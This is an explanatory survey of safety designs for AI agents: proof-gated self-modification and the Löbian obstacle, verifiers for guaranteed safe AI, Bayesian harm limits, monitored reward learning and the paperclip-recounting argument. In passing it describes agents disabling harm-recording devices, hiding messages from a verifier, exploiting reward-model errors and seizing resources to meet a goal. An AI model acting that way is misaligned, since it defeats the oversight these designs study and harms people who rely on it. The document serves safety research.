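In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to push its way past bottles that looked alike but differed in weight and balance. Tipping a bottle too far counted as unsafe. With loosening allowed, the arm succeeded in 45 of 55 trials and tipped a bottle too far in two. With the assumed amount of random movement set slightly higher, it succeeded in 42 and tipped no bottles too far. The difference could be chance with so few trials, but fewer successes and fewer violations are what one would expect from a more cautious robot.

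## Acting only on proof

The bounds in the last section were statistical, so the agent always had some chance of entering unsafe ground. A formal proof is stricter. It starts from stated axioms and follows rules that a short program can check, so its conclusion can be false only if an axiom is false. Several designs let an agent act only when it has such a proof, or a proved upper limit on the chance of harm.

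### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with one program that does a job, such as cleaning offices, and another that searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and the utility it should maximize. The search program generates possible rewrites and, for each one, tries to prove a *target theorem*, which states that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. The machine makes the rewrite as soon as the search program finds a proof.

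If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so the theorem compares the rewrite with everything the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, the machine never accepts a rewrite too early. But the comparison makes the theorem harder to prove, because the machine has to reason about its own future discoveries.

The machine may never find a proof. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a rewrite helps may be one of them. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore such improvements, and that in some specially constructed environments it could never prove any target theorem.

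Even when a proof exists, the search can take too long. The search program tries every possible proof-writing program and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about 1/10²⁰ of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search takes roughly 10²³ steps to find it, or three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber proves that the search is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, but in this example the constant is 10²⁰.

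The default action is fairly harmless because the machine keeps running its original program. A cleaning robot built this way would still clean every night, though it would also keep spending part of its time searching for proofs. Schmidhuber lists changing that share of time among the simplest possible rewrites, but the machine would first have to prove the change helps. It could therefore spend too much time on verification for as long as it runs.

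Schmidhuber argues that these limits shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much either if nobody can prove a rewrite is useful. But people often adopt changes because they pass tests, and recent self-improving programs do the same. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that one of them, DGM, went from solving 20% of a set of software problems to 50%. Another, AIDE², keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

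### The Löbian obstacle

A deeper problem arises when the rewritten agent will also act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain it in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* using an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing. A component that the designer doesn't fully trust suggests another action, along with a proof that this action is at least as good as the default. If the proof is valid, the agent follows the suggestion.

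Suppose the cleaning robot works this way, using a proof system T. It could switch to a faster program that also acts only on proofs in T. To approve the new program, the robot would like to reason as follows:

1. The new program will depart from the default only if it has a proof in T that its action is at least as good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the new program does will be at least as good as the default.

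The robot can prove the first step by reading the new program's code. The second step is where it gets stuck. *Löb's theorem*, from 1955, applies to any proof system T that is strong enough for arithmetic, and to any statement φ:

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ

T can therefore prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. For example, let φ be "0 = 1". The sentence "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that T is consistent. If T proved that sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

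The same thing happens with the robot's actions. If T proved the second step for every action the new program might take, it would also prove that each of those actions, including ramming a door, is at least as good as the default. An ordinary system such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't prove this if it is sound, so the robot can't complete the argument and rejects the new program.

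The robot could still approve a program whose every action it can work out in advance, such as a fixed cleaning timetable. But the usual reason for switching to a more capable program is that it will find plans the current one can't.

Another option is a successor with a weaker proof system. Call ZFC T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. A robot using T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the robot is using T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way. It has to choose between staying as it is and accepting successors that can prove less and less.

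Fallenstein and Soares point out a further difficulty for Gödel machines, which remain Gödel machines by default. An inconsistent proof system can prove anything, so a machine with inconsistent axioms might happen to approve the best possible program. A Gödel machine can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it can't rule out that staying as it is would lead to this accident, and therefore can't prove that a rewrite would be better. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed machine that accepts any rewrite it can prove is no worse, but it would generally have to rule out the same accident.

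### The procrastination paradox

Adding an axiom that lets the agent trust its own future proofs causes the opposite problem. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is that a button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

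This informal argument works only if the agent doesn't mind delay, like the robot with free checks in the worked model.

An agent that uses ZFC presses the button. Pressing is the default in this example, and the agent can't prove that waiting is as good because it can't prove that its future proofs will be correct. The Löbian obstacle therefore blocks the bad argument for waiting as well as good arguments.

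### Ways around the obstacle

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound proof systems in which each can prove that the next is sound, but only for a limited class of statements. These are statements that a computer can check up to any given time, such as "the agent never destroys the world" in a computable environment. An agent that moves along this sequence can rewrite itself forever.

"Someone will eventually press the button" is outside this class, because no amount of waiting could refute it. Discounted rewards can fit, because there is a limit on the total reward after any given date, and that limit shrinks as the date moves further away. The agent can compare two plans up to that date and allow for the rewards that could come later. This solution therefore restricts the goals an agent can have, or at least how it discounts future rewards.

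Another approach is to reason with probabilities. According to Fallenstein and Soares, a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties when they rewrite themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

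*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test of each change. The test limits the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help, but it can also reject real improvements.

Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is poorly suited to reasoning about the physical world. They expect self-improving systems to use it to reason about their own code, where very high confidence may be desirable. The obstacle matters less to an agent that can act on good evidence about its successor instead of proof.

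### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring proofs about what an AI system does in the world. In this framework, a *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification according to the model. The cleaning robot might submit its plan for the night to a verifier, which would let it start only after proving that the chance of hitting someone is below one in a million.

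Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a limit on the chance of failure with a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees require at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible situations it hasn't covered yet.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that the system can satisfy completely, so that the pressure to optimize stops once the system has satisfied it, as it did with the cap on doubt in the worked model.

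The world model can specify a range of human behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do, and the verifier then has to show that the plan is safe for everything in that range. Suppose the cleaning robot takes half a second to stop. If the model assumes that people move at up to 2 metres per second, the robot has to stay at least a metre away from them, plus its own stopping distance. If the designer allows for sprinters at 10 metres per second, the distance grows to five metres, and the robot can't pass anyone in a corridor.

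The model itself could still be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 10,000, this gives 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. For 100,000 steps it gives less than 0.01%.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could deploy a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. A slow verifier could thus stop a system that is working well. Because stopping isn't always safe, they also call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

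The backup can also make the proof easier. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple's co-author Nora Ammann, describes a design in which the verifier checks only whether the backup could still recover over the next few steps. Ammann argues that guarantees over short periods could therefore achieve a lot.

### A proved limit on the chance of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a verifier for cases where the correct world model is unknown. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it keeps a set of plausible world models. It blocks an action if any of them gives a chance of harm above a chosen limit.

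To choose the set, the verifier ranks the theories by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (starting probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate in the set. This holds for every action at every step.

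They tested the idea on an "exploding bandit", a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions. Each action has some of ten features, and each feature in an unknown subset adds one point to the action's average reward. Actual rewards vary randomly around that average. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the game ends, so the agent's goal of earning high rewards conflicts with safety. The game also ends if the verifier blocks all ten actions.

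With α close to 0, the verifier blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler verifier that averaged the theories' estimates.

The setup helps explain the paralysis. There are 1,024 theories, one for each possible subset of features, and all are equally probable at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000. With any α low enough for a guarantee, the verifier starts with all 1,024 theories, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. If the limit on the chance of an explosion is 10%, that theory alone rules out any action with three or more features. By this calculation, the verifier would block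 all ten actions before the first move in about 57% of games. In those games, the agent would never find out that the theory was wrong, because it learns only by acting.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. They note that some simple theories may wrongly predict harm yet fit any amount of data. A possible remedy is to have a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

One advantage of a low α is that it can help the verifier stop an agent from disabling the device that records harm. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the device has recorded harm" make the same predictions until the device fails, so a verifier with a low enough α is likely to keep both. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the verifier can block the agent's first attempt.

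### Proofs about models and the physical world

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the guaranteed-safe framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model is close enough to reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort studying the threats directly.

The disagreement is clearest in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a system that would make a DNA sequence only after verifying that its risk is low. Critics object that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann replies that the model needs to be right but not precise. The verifier could check every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no combination would let it into a cell.

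Ammann acknowledges that this test would also block some useful gene therapies.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build models that are both sound and useful in this way. Another critic asks what such a model of human psychology would look like. Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. He recommends it for areas such as power grids and supply chains. If a designer required proofs outside such areas, the verifier would probably have to block most useful actions.

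Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, and that accurate enough models must therefore be possible. But such a system needs to be right only about the plan it carries out, while a verifier has to be right about every plan it approves.

Ammann proposes an even stricter test for cases where the AI system might hide messages in its answers. The verifier would have to prove that an answer is the only correct one, so the system could only give that answer or decline. A cleaning robot with two equally good routes would fail this test, so Ammann suggests limiting how much choice the system has when uniqueness is too hard to prove.

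### Cheaper proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialized labour. AI systems can now write long formal proofs, so verification takes much less work. A robot can get its certificate sooner when one exists, but Löb's theorem still applies however good the prover is. Faster proofs also don't correct a floor plan with a missing door, although AI can help people write and check such models.

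Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally focused on guarantees for systems that control physical equipment. ARIA (2025) announced a wider aim that includes verifying software and hardware. ARIA has cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme is now building tools that let large groups of AI agents produce formally verified work, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*. ARIA attributes the change to rapid AI progress and plans to apply the tools to cybersecurity.

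This method suits software better, because the verifier can check the same code the computer will run. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

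## Paying to look, and when to stop looking

Often an agent's only evidence that an action was good is the reward it sees afterwards, and it may not see every reward. Suppose a supervisor grades the cleaning robot's work on some nights, but nobody ever grades its work in the locked archive, which still needs cleaning. The robot has to decide how much effort to put into getting graded and what to assume about its work in the archive.

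Researchers model this situation as a *monitored Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard setting of states, actions and rewards from the first section, and the monitored version adds a *monitor* with its own states, actions and rewards. After each action, the monitor either shows the agent the true reward or hides it. For example, asking for a grade might deduct 0.2 points and work only while the supervisor is in the building. The agent has to maximize the total of all rewards, including the ones it never sees.

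*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that can go right, up or left. Right leads to a snake and up leads to gold bars. Left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which, however often it goes left.

Their standard for such cases is the *minimax-optimal* policy, which does as well as possible assuming that every permanently hidden reward has the lowest possible value. The agent therefore takes the gold, even if the chest is on the left. A designer who knew about the chest would want the agent to go left, but the agent has no way to find that out.

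### Optimism, pessimism and a budget for looking

An optimistic agent adds an exploration bonus to rewards it knows little about, typically β/√N, where β is a constant and N is the number of times the agent has seen the reward. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one sighting and 0.1 after a hundred. If the monitor always hides the reward, the bonus never shrinks because N never grows, so the agent goes left forever.

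Optimism can also stop an agent from giving up reward to look. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example in which an agent starts near a small coin, with a large coin at the far end of a corridor. The agent can see the coins' values only if it first pushes a button, which reduces its reward. An optimistic agent assumes both coins are equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one and has no reason to push the button. Since it never sees the reward, it never corrects its estimate. It would do better to push the button, learn that the far coin is larger, and from then on collect that coin without looking.

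Pessimism solves the problem of the treasure chest. If the agent assigns the lowest possible value to every reward it has never seen, it stops going left. But it will also avoid rewards that are hard, but not impossible, to see. If the supervisor grades one visit in twenty, a pessimistic robot may give up long before its first grade, or never visit.

Kazemipour and colleagues' method alternates between two kinds of episode. In an *optimize* episode, the agent does its task and assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen. In an *observe* episode, it ignores the task and tries to see those rewards. It goes where it might still succeed, based on the highest chance of success that is plausible after n failed attempts:

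1 − e^(−b/n)

The designer chooses the constant b. With b = 3, the figure is 26% after 10 failures, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000, so the archive gradually becomes less attractive than places the robot has tried less often.

The designer also sets how many observe episodes the agent gets. In the experiments, this number grew with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With base 2, for example, the agent would observe in about 10 of its first 1,000 episodes and about 20 of its first million.

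Kazemipour and colleagues describe deciding when to stop trying to observe as essentially an optimal stopping problem. It is harder than the problem in the worked model, where the robot knew how reliable its sensor was and needed only a few more checks as the penalty grew. An agent that has never seen a reward doesn't know whether its chance of seeing it is small or zero. If the supervisor grades 5% of visits to a room, the robot must make 59 visits before the chance of seeing no grade falls below 5%. If the supervisor grades 1%, it must make 299 visits, and at 0.1% it must make 2,995. A fixed budget of visits will therefore miss some rewards that the agent could have seen eventually. A budget that keeps growing avoids this, but the agent never stops visiting the archive to look for a grade.

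### How long it takes to learn

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings and with high probability, their agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value on all but about

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, counting the monitor's as well as the environment's, H is the maximum length of an episode, and γ is the discount factor. The remaining symbol, ρ, is the smallest non-zero chance of observing a reward.

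Halving ρ doubles the bound as long as 1/ρ is larger than the number of states, |S|. When rewards are easier to see, learning how actions change the state takes longer than learning the rewards, and |S| replaces 1/ρ in the bound. Permanently hidden rewards don't affect ρ, because the agent can meet the minimax standard without learning them.

Kazemipour and colleagues study a simple problem in which the agent chooses among k actions and sees each reward with probability ρ. They show that, in some cases, any method that reliably finds an action within ε of the best needs a number of trials at least proportional to k/(ρε²), so a better algorithm could not remove the dependence on ρ.

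The bound is far too large to use in practice. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is 10¹³ before multiplying by the number of states, the number of actions, the episode length and 1/ρ. The theory also puts all the observe episodes at the start of training, but Kazemipour and colleagues spread them out and tuned the other settings by hand.

They tested the method on a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1 and a snake worth −10. Some cells were also worth −10, but the monitor always hid their rewards. The agent could see the other rewards only while the monitor was on, which deducted 0.2 points per step. The best policy was to switch the monitor off if it was on and take the shortest path to the chest that avoided the snake and the cells with hidden rewards.

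The agent learned this policy even when the monitor, while on, revealed rewards only 5% of the time, but learning took much longer than with a fully reliable monitor. When Kazemipour and colleagues told the agent in advance how the 5% monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps on average. An earlier algorithm by Parisi and colleagues kept visiting the hidden cells because it started with a random guess about their value and never corrected it. The hidden cells were as bad as the snake, so assuming the worst was correct. If one of them had held the treasure, an agent that assumed the worst would have missed it.

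The new method also beat the earlier algorithm on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. These results are evidence that the method learns faster, but they don't test its pessimism, because the benchmarks have no permanently hidden rewards.

### Guessing the rewards nobody shows

The method counts visits to each state, which is impossible when there are too many states. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulated a plant-watering robot with more than 10¹⁸ possible states. The robot earned 1 point for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one. It also lost 0.2 points on every step when it asked for monitoring.

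How often the robot asked for monitoring depended on how it treated rewards it didn't see. One version counted them as zero and asked all the time. It valued watering a dry plant at 0.8 with monitoring and zero without, so it kept accepting a penalty to see rewards it would have received anyway. Another version used a neural network to predict unseen rewards and soon stopped asking.

Prediction also helped where monitoring was impossible. When the monitor covered only half the room, the robot learned to water plants properly in both halves. In theory this problem is unsolvable, because the robot cannot tell from its observations whether plants in the other half should stay dry. The robot succeeded because the two halves were alike. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering them lost a point, the robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants.

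To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 reward models, repeatedly drew ten of them, and trained the policy to do better on whichever of the ten gave it the lowest score. They also moved some cacti into the monitored half and added unfamiliar plants to the other half. The original robot watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, although this varied widely between runs. The cautious robot watered that type about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants slightly more than the original. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the unfamiliar plants need water.

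### Checking a sample

Developers often have a free but unreliable score, and can pay to find out whether a task really succeeded. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, proves that an agent sometimes needs paid verification. Suppose two worlds look identical to the agent, but whatever succeeds in one fails in the other. If perfect success is possible in both, then in one of those worlds any agent that buys no verification has at least a 50% chance of falling short by at least half the maximum score.

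The agent may not need much verification, though. Wang trained a language model on arithmetic using a reward model with exploitable errors. Training on the reward model's scores alone reduced accuracy from 82% to 32%. Verifying 5% of the answers and using the results to correct the scores' average error raised accuracy to 98%, the same as verifying every answer.

The kind of check also matters. Wang distinguishes verifying the outcome at the end of a task from *audits*, which reveal hidden facts along the way. When success depended on a combination of four hidden events, learning from outcomes alone cost 87 times as much as learning with audits.

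### Rewards and states

An agent can usually check a reward less often as it learns what the reward is. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* that this may not be true of hidden states, which keep changing at random. The cleaning robot needs to learn only once what the supervisor thinks of streaky windows, but it has to check every night whether someone is in the office. An agent that never stops checking is therefore not necessarily checking too much.

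Checking can also do harm that shows up only later. Gao and colleagues study a health app that uses surveys to check on its users. Frequent surveys burden users and may make them less engaged with the app and its advice less effective. The agent accounts for this by learning how a survey affects the user's future state, whereas the robot in the worked model lost a fixed 0.05 points per check.

### When more uncertainty leads to less measuring

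*Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* (Krale, Simão and colleagues, 2023) shows that a worst-case planner can measure less when it knows less. The agent can give up a fixed amount of reward, c, to learn its exact state. It knows only a range for the probability of each outcome, and it plans for the worst probabilities in that range.

In their example, the agent is in either a lucky or an unlucky state and can't tell which. A risky action earns 1 in the lucky state and −1 in the unlucky one, while a safe action earns 0 in both. Measuring deducts 0.2, but it lets the agent take the risky action only when it is lucky. If p is the probability of the unlucky state, the options are worth:

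- risky action without measuring: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- safe action without measuring: 0
- measuring first: (1 − p) − 0.2 = 0.8 − p

Measuring beats the risky action when p is above 0.2, and beats the safe action when p is below 0.8. The planner always uses the highest p in its range. Suppose the true value is 0.1 and the designer gives the agent wider and wider ranges:

| Highest p in the range | Risky | Safe | Measure | Agent's choice | Average result at the true p |
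| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | Risky | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | Measure | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | Measure | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | Safe | 0 |

As uncertainty grows, the agent first starts measuring and then stops. With the widest range, it expects a measurement to bring bad news nine times out of ten, and a one-in-ten chance of earning 1 doesn't justify the 0.2 penalty for measuring. It therefore doesn't measure and earns nothing, although the news would usually have been good. Krale and colleagues consider this reasonable against a real adversary, as in security, but not when the range only reflects limited data.

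Worst-case planning can also make an agent measure too much. In another of their examples, one action earns 0.8 in the first state, a different action earns 1 in the second, and the wrong action earns nothing. The probability of the first state could be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent measures, the worst case is a probability of 1, where it earns 0.8 before the deduction for measuring. If it doesn't measure, the worst case is a probability of 5/9, where either action earns only about 0.44 on average. The planner will therefore accept a deduction of up to about 0.36. But if the true probability is 0.9, always taking the first action earns 0.72 on average and choosing correctly every time earns 0.82, so measuring adds only 0.1 before the deduction.

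### Measurement leniency

Krale and colleagues address too little measuring with *measurement leniency*. The agent still plans for the worst case when choosing its other actions, but it measures if measuring is worthwhile under either the worst-case model or a less pessimistic one. In the lucky-unlucky example, with a range from 0 to 0.9, the less pessimistic model might use the midpoint, 0.45. Measuring is then worth 0.35, so the agent measures.

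Leniency can lower the agent's worst-case value by at most

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

because the agent only adds measurements, and each one deducts c. With c = 0.2, the limit is 2 points for γ = 0.9 and 20 points for γ = 0.99. An agent would lose that much only if it made an extra measurement on every step and none of them helped. In the lucky-unlucky example, leniency lowers the worst-case value by just 0.1, from 0 to −0.1.

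An extra measurement is useful only if the result changes what the agent does. If the worst-case plan takes the same action in both states, measuring is a waste, even if a plan based on the less pessimistic model would take a different action in each. The method therefore has to value each measurement by its effect on what the cautious agent will do.

In a simulated maze, two of the three lenient versions did slightly worse than the fully cautious agent when the world was as bad as the planner assumed, but better when it was much more favourable. In a simulation of a drone flying down a windy corridor, leniency made no significant difference, possibly because the worst case already encouraged frequent measuring. Krale and colleagues leave open whether leniency matters in realistic settings.

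### Ambiguity aversion and experimentation

Economists call a dislike of unknown probabilities *ambiguity aversion*. The classic example is Ellsberg's choice between two urns of red and blue balls, one with equal numbers of each and one with unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they are given, and no single estimate of the second urn's proportions can explain that. Economists often model such people as holding a set of possible beliefs and planning for the worst case among them.

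*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2017) adds the option of paying to learn about the second urn before betting. As in the lucky-unlucky example, more ambiguity leads to more sampling up to a cutoff, beyond which the best plan is to learn nothing and bet on the known urn. In a version of Wald's test, Epstein and Ji also show that a worst-case planner may stop sampling when an ordinary planner holding any single belief from its set would continue. The short-sighted robot in the worked model gave up because it planned badly, but Epstein and Ji's decision-maker already plans perfectly, so the designer would have to change the objective or narrow the set of beliefs to make it sample.

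Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) study a worst-case planner that updates each of its possible beliefs separately, which can make it abandon its earlier plans. It experiments for longer than an ordinary planner would when uncertainty is modest, but may stop too early when uncertainty is high, so that it does not later experiment too much.

Some people behave similarly. Epstein and Ji cite an experiment by Trautmann and Zeckhauser, *Shunning Uncertainty*, in which some participants passed up free chances to learn about an ambiguous urn. According to *Learning-by-Doing in an Ambiguous Environment*, people's attitudes to ambiguity, but not to ordinary risk, predicted how much they explored in a separate game.

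In the thesis *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Anderson (2012) tested people who chose repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. They undervalued what they could learn by trying an option but offered too much to be told its true average. Anderson considers ambiguity aversion a likely cause, though the errors didn't change with the mean and spread of the payoffs in the way that theory predicts. A pessimistic agent with a mentor might make both errors, refusing to try an unfamiliar option while asking the mentor about it more often than the answer is worth.

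Too little experimentation can also sustain itself, as it did for the robot that never tried the shortcut. The agent learns the odds of its familiar actions more and more precisely, so those actions look better and better when it plans for the worst case. Game theorists call this stable pattern a *self-confirming equilibrium* because nothing the players experience contradicts the beliefs behind their choices. More caution can sometimes weaken the pattern. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that the familiar action may depend more heavily on the agent's model being right than some alternative does, which would give a more cautious agent a reason to switch.

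## Goals whose completion can never be confirmed

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still have miscounted, or a clip might not meet the specification. A penalty for each observation would eventually give the agent a reason to stop checking, but this agent doesn't face one. If it has resources to spare, testing again is better than stopping, because the test might reveal a mistake it can still fix. The same is true after every test, so a very small goal could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit.

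Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* raises the number to a million and describes the agent "counting and recounting the paperclips". If the goal is at least a million, the agent can also make spare clips in case some don't qualify, but if the goal is exactly a million, it can only keep checking, because spare clips would put it over the target.

Suppose an agent scores 1 point for a correct total and 0 for a wrong one, and its first count has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. Each recount finds and corrects nine out of ten remaining errors. The first recount adds 0.0009 points to the agent's expected score, and the second adds 0.00009. The gain keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the eleventh recount adds about a tenth of a trillionth of a point.

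In the worked model, the cleaning robot could always avoid the penalty for doubt by staying out of the office. The paperclip agent cannot avoid it, because whether it keeps working or stops, its expected score is 1 minus its remaining doubt.

### What the argument assumes

Bostrom explicitly states the first assumption, that the action has no relevant downside for the agent and no alternative has a higher expected utility. He thinks a very advanced agent could come close to meeting it. Once the agent can build a spacecraft that copies itself, a single launch is enough to collect resources across much of the universe. Discounting the future wouldn't necessarily stop the expansion, because it reduces the present weight of a later launch's downsides and benefits by the same factor.

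The agent must also be able to learn something new and act on it. If the paperclips have left on a ship the agent can't reach, a recount can't improve the shipment.

When a sensor has a blind spot like the cleaning robot's, checking again with the same sensor is useless, but a powerful agent can seek more resources to build a different one. The agent might also doubt its own reasoning. According to John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom imagines the agent building a huge computer to make sure it hasn't failed in some obscure way.

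Finally, the agent has to maximize, which means acting on any gain in expected utility, however small. An ordinary computer program might not do this. Standard 64-bit arithmetic can't distinguish 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ from 1, so after fourteen recounts the program would calculate that success was certain and another recount was worth nothing. If it stored the probability of failure instead of the probability of success, it could continue for about 300 more recounts.

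### A price or a deadline

The first count leaves a doubt of 0.001, so all the recounts together can add at most 0.001 points. Even a tiny penalty per recount therefore ends the checking quickly. The agent stops after three recounts if each deducts a millionth of a point, and after nine if each deducts a trillionth. As in the worked model, the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the stakes.

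A second goal can also act as a price. If the agent could be making staples, time spent recounting paperclips means fewer staples.

The main difficulty is penalizing everything the agent uses. A penalty on electricity from its own meter gives it no reason to leave other people's computers alone. In *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, one reader suggests limiting the energy the agent can use, but adds that the limit would "somehow" have to include all activity under the agent's control.

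But if the goal has a deadline, such as having exactly a million paperclips at midnight, recounting after midnight cannot change whether the agent succeeded. Before midnight, the agent still has a reason to use all the resources it can get, which might be a lot if it acts fast.

The agent's clock could also be wrong. If the agent assigns even a one-in-a-billion chance to the deadline not having passed, an unpenalized recount still has positive expected value. A deadline therefore stops the idealized agent only if recounting carries a penalty, even an extremely small one, or if something outside the agent ends the run.

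### Good enough

*Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for an option that meets some standard rather than for the best one. A designer could tell the agent to stop once it is 95% sure that it has made the paperclips. In the example, it would stop after the first count.

A threshold works only if the agent can reach it. Risk-sensitive satisficing, an algorithm used to study a related problem, looks for an action whose average reward exceeds a target. It tracks how far the rewards from each action have fallen short of the target and, according to *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025), stops exploring once it finds an action that exceeds it.

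Suppose two actions yield average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. An agent with a target of 0.5 can settle on the first, but if the target is 0.7, both fall short, and on average each use of an action adds to its total shortfall. If the agent always picks the action with the smaller total, it will keep choosing the worse one about a quarter of the time, forever. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that exploration fails to settle when the target is too high. These agents compare actions rather than check finished work, but a paperclip agent that needs 99.9999% confidence and has a blind spot of 1 in 9,000 would similarly never reach its target.

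Another weakness of a threshold the agent can reach is that it gives no reason to choose one passing plan over another. If the threshold is 95%, counting the clips twice passes, but so does seizing every factory in the region to build counting machines. Danaher reports Bostrom's reply that nothing guarantees the agent will reach 95% in a way people would find natural.

The agent's behavior depends on how it searches for plans. An agent that considers simple plans first and takes the first one that passes would probably count the clips and stop. If the goal is so difficult that only extreme plans pass, searching in that order won't prevent the agent from choosing one. The agent might also build a second agent that maximizes, since that could be an effective way to pass.

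*only optimize to 95*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, discusses a magic broomstick that has to fill a cauldron without flooding the house. The journalist Tom Chivers had reportedly asked Eliezer Yudkowsky about telling the broomstick to become 95% sure that the cauldron was full, and Yudkowsky knew of no problem with it. A reply suggests that there is a problem if the broomstick has to remain at exactly 95%, because it will expect later observations to change its confidence and so will have more work to do.

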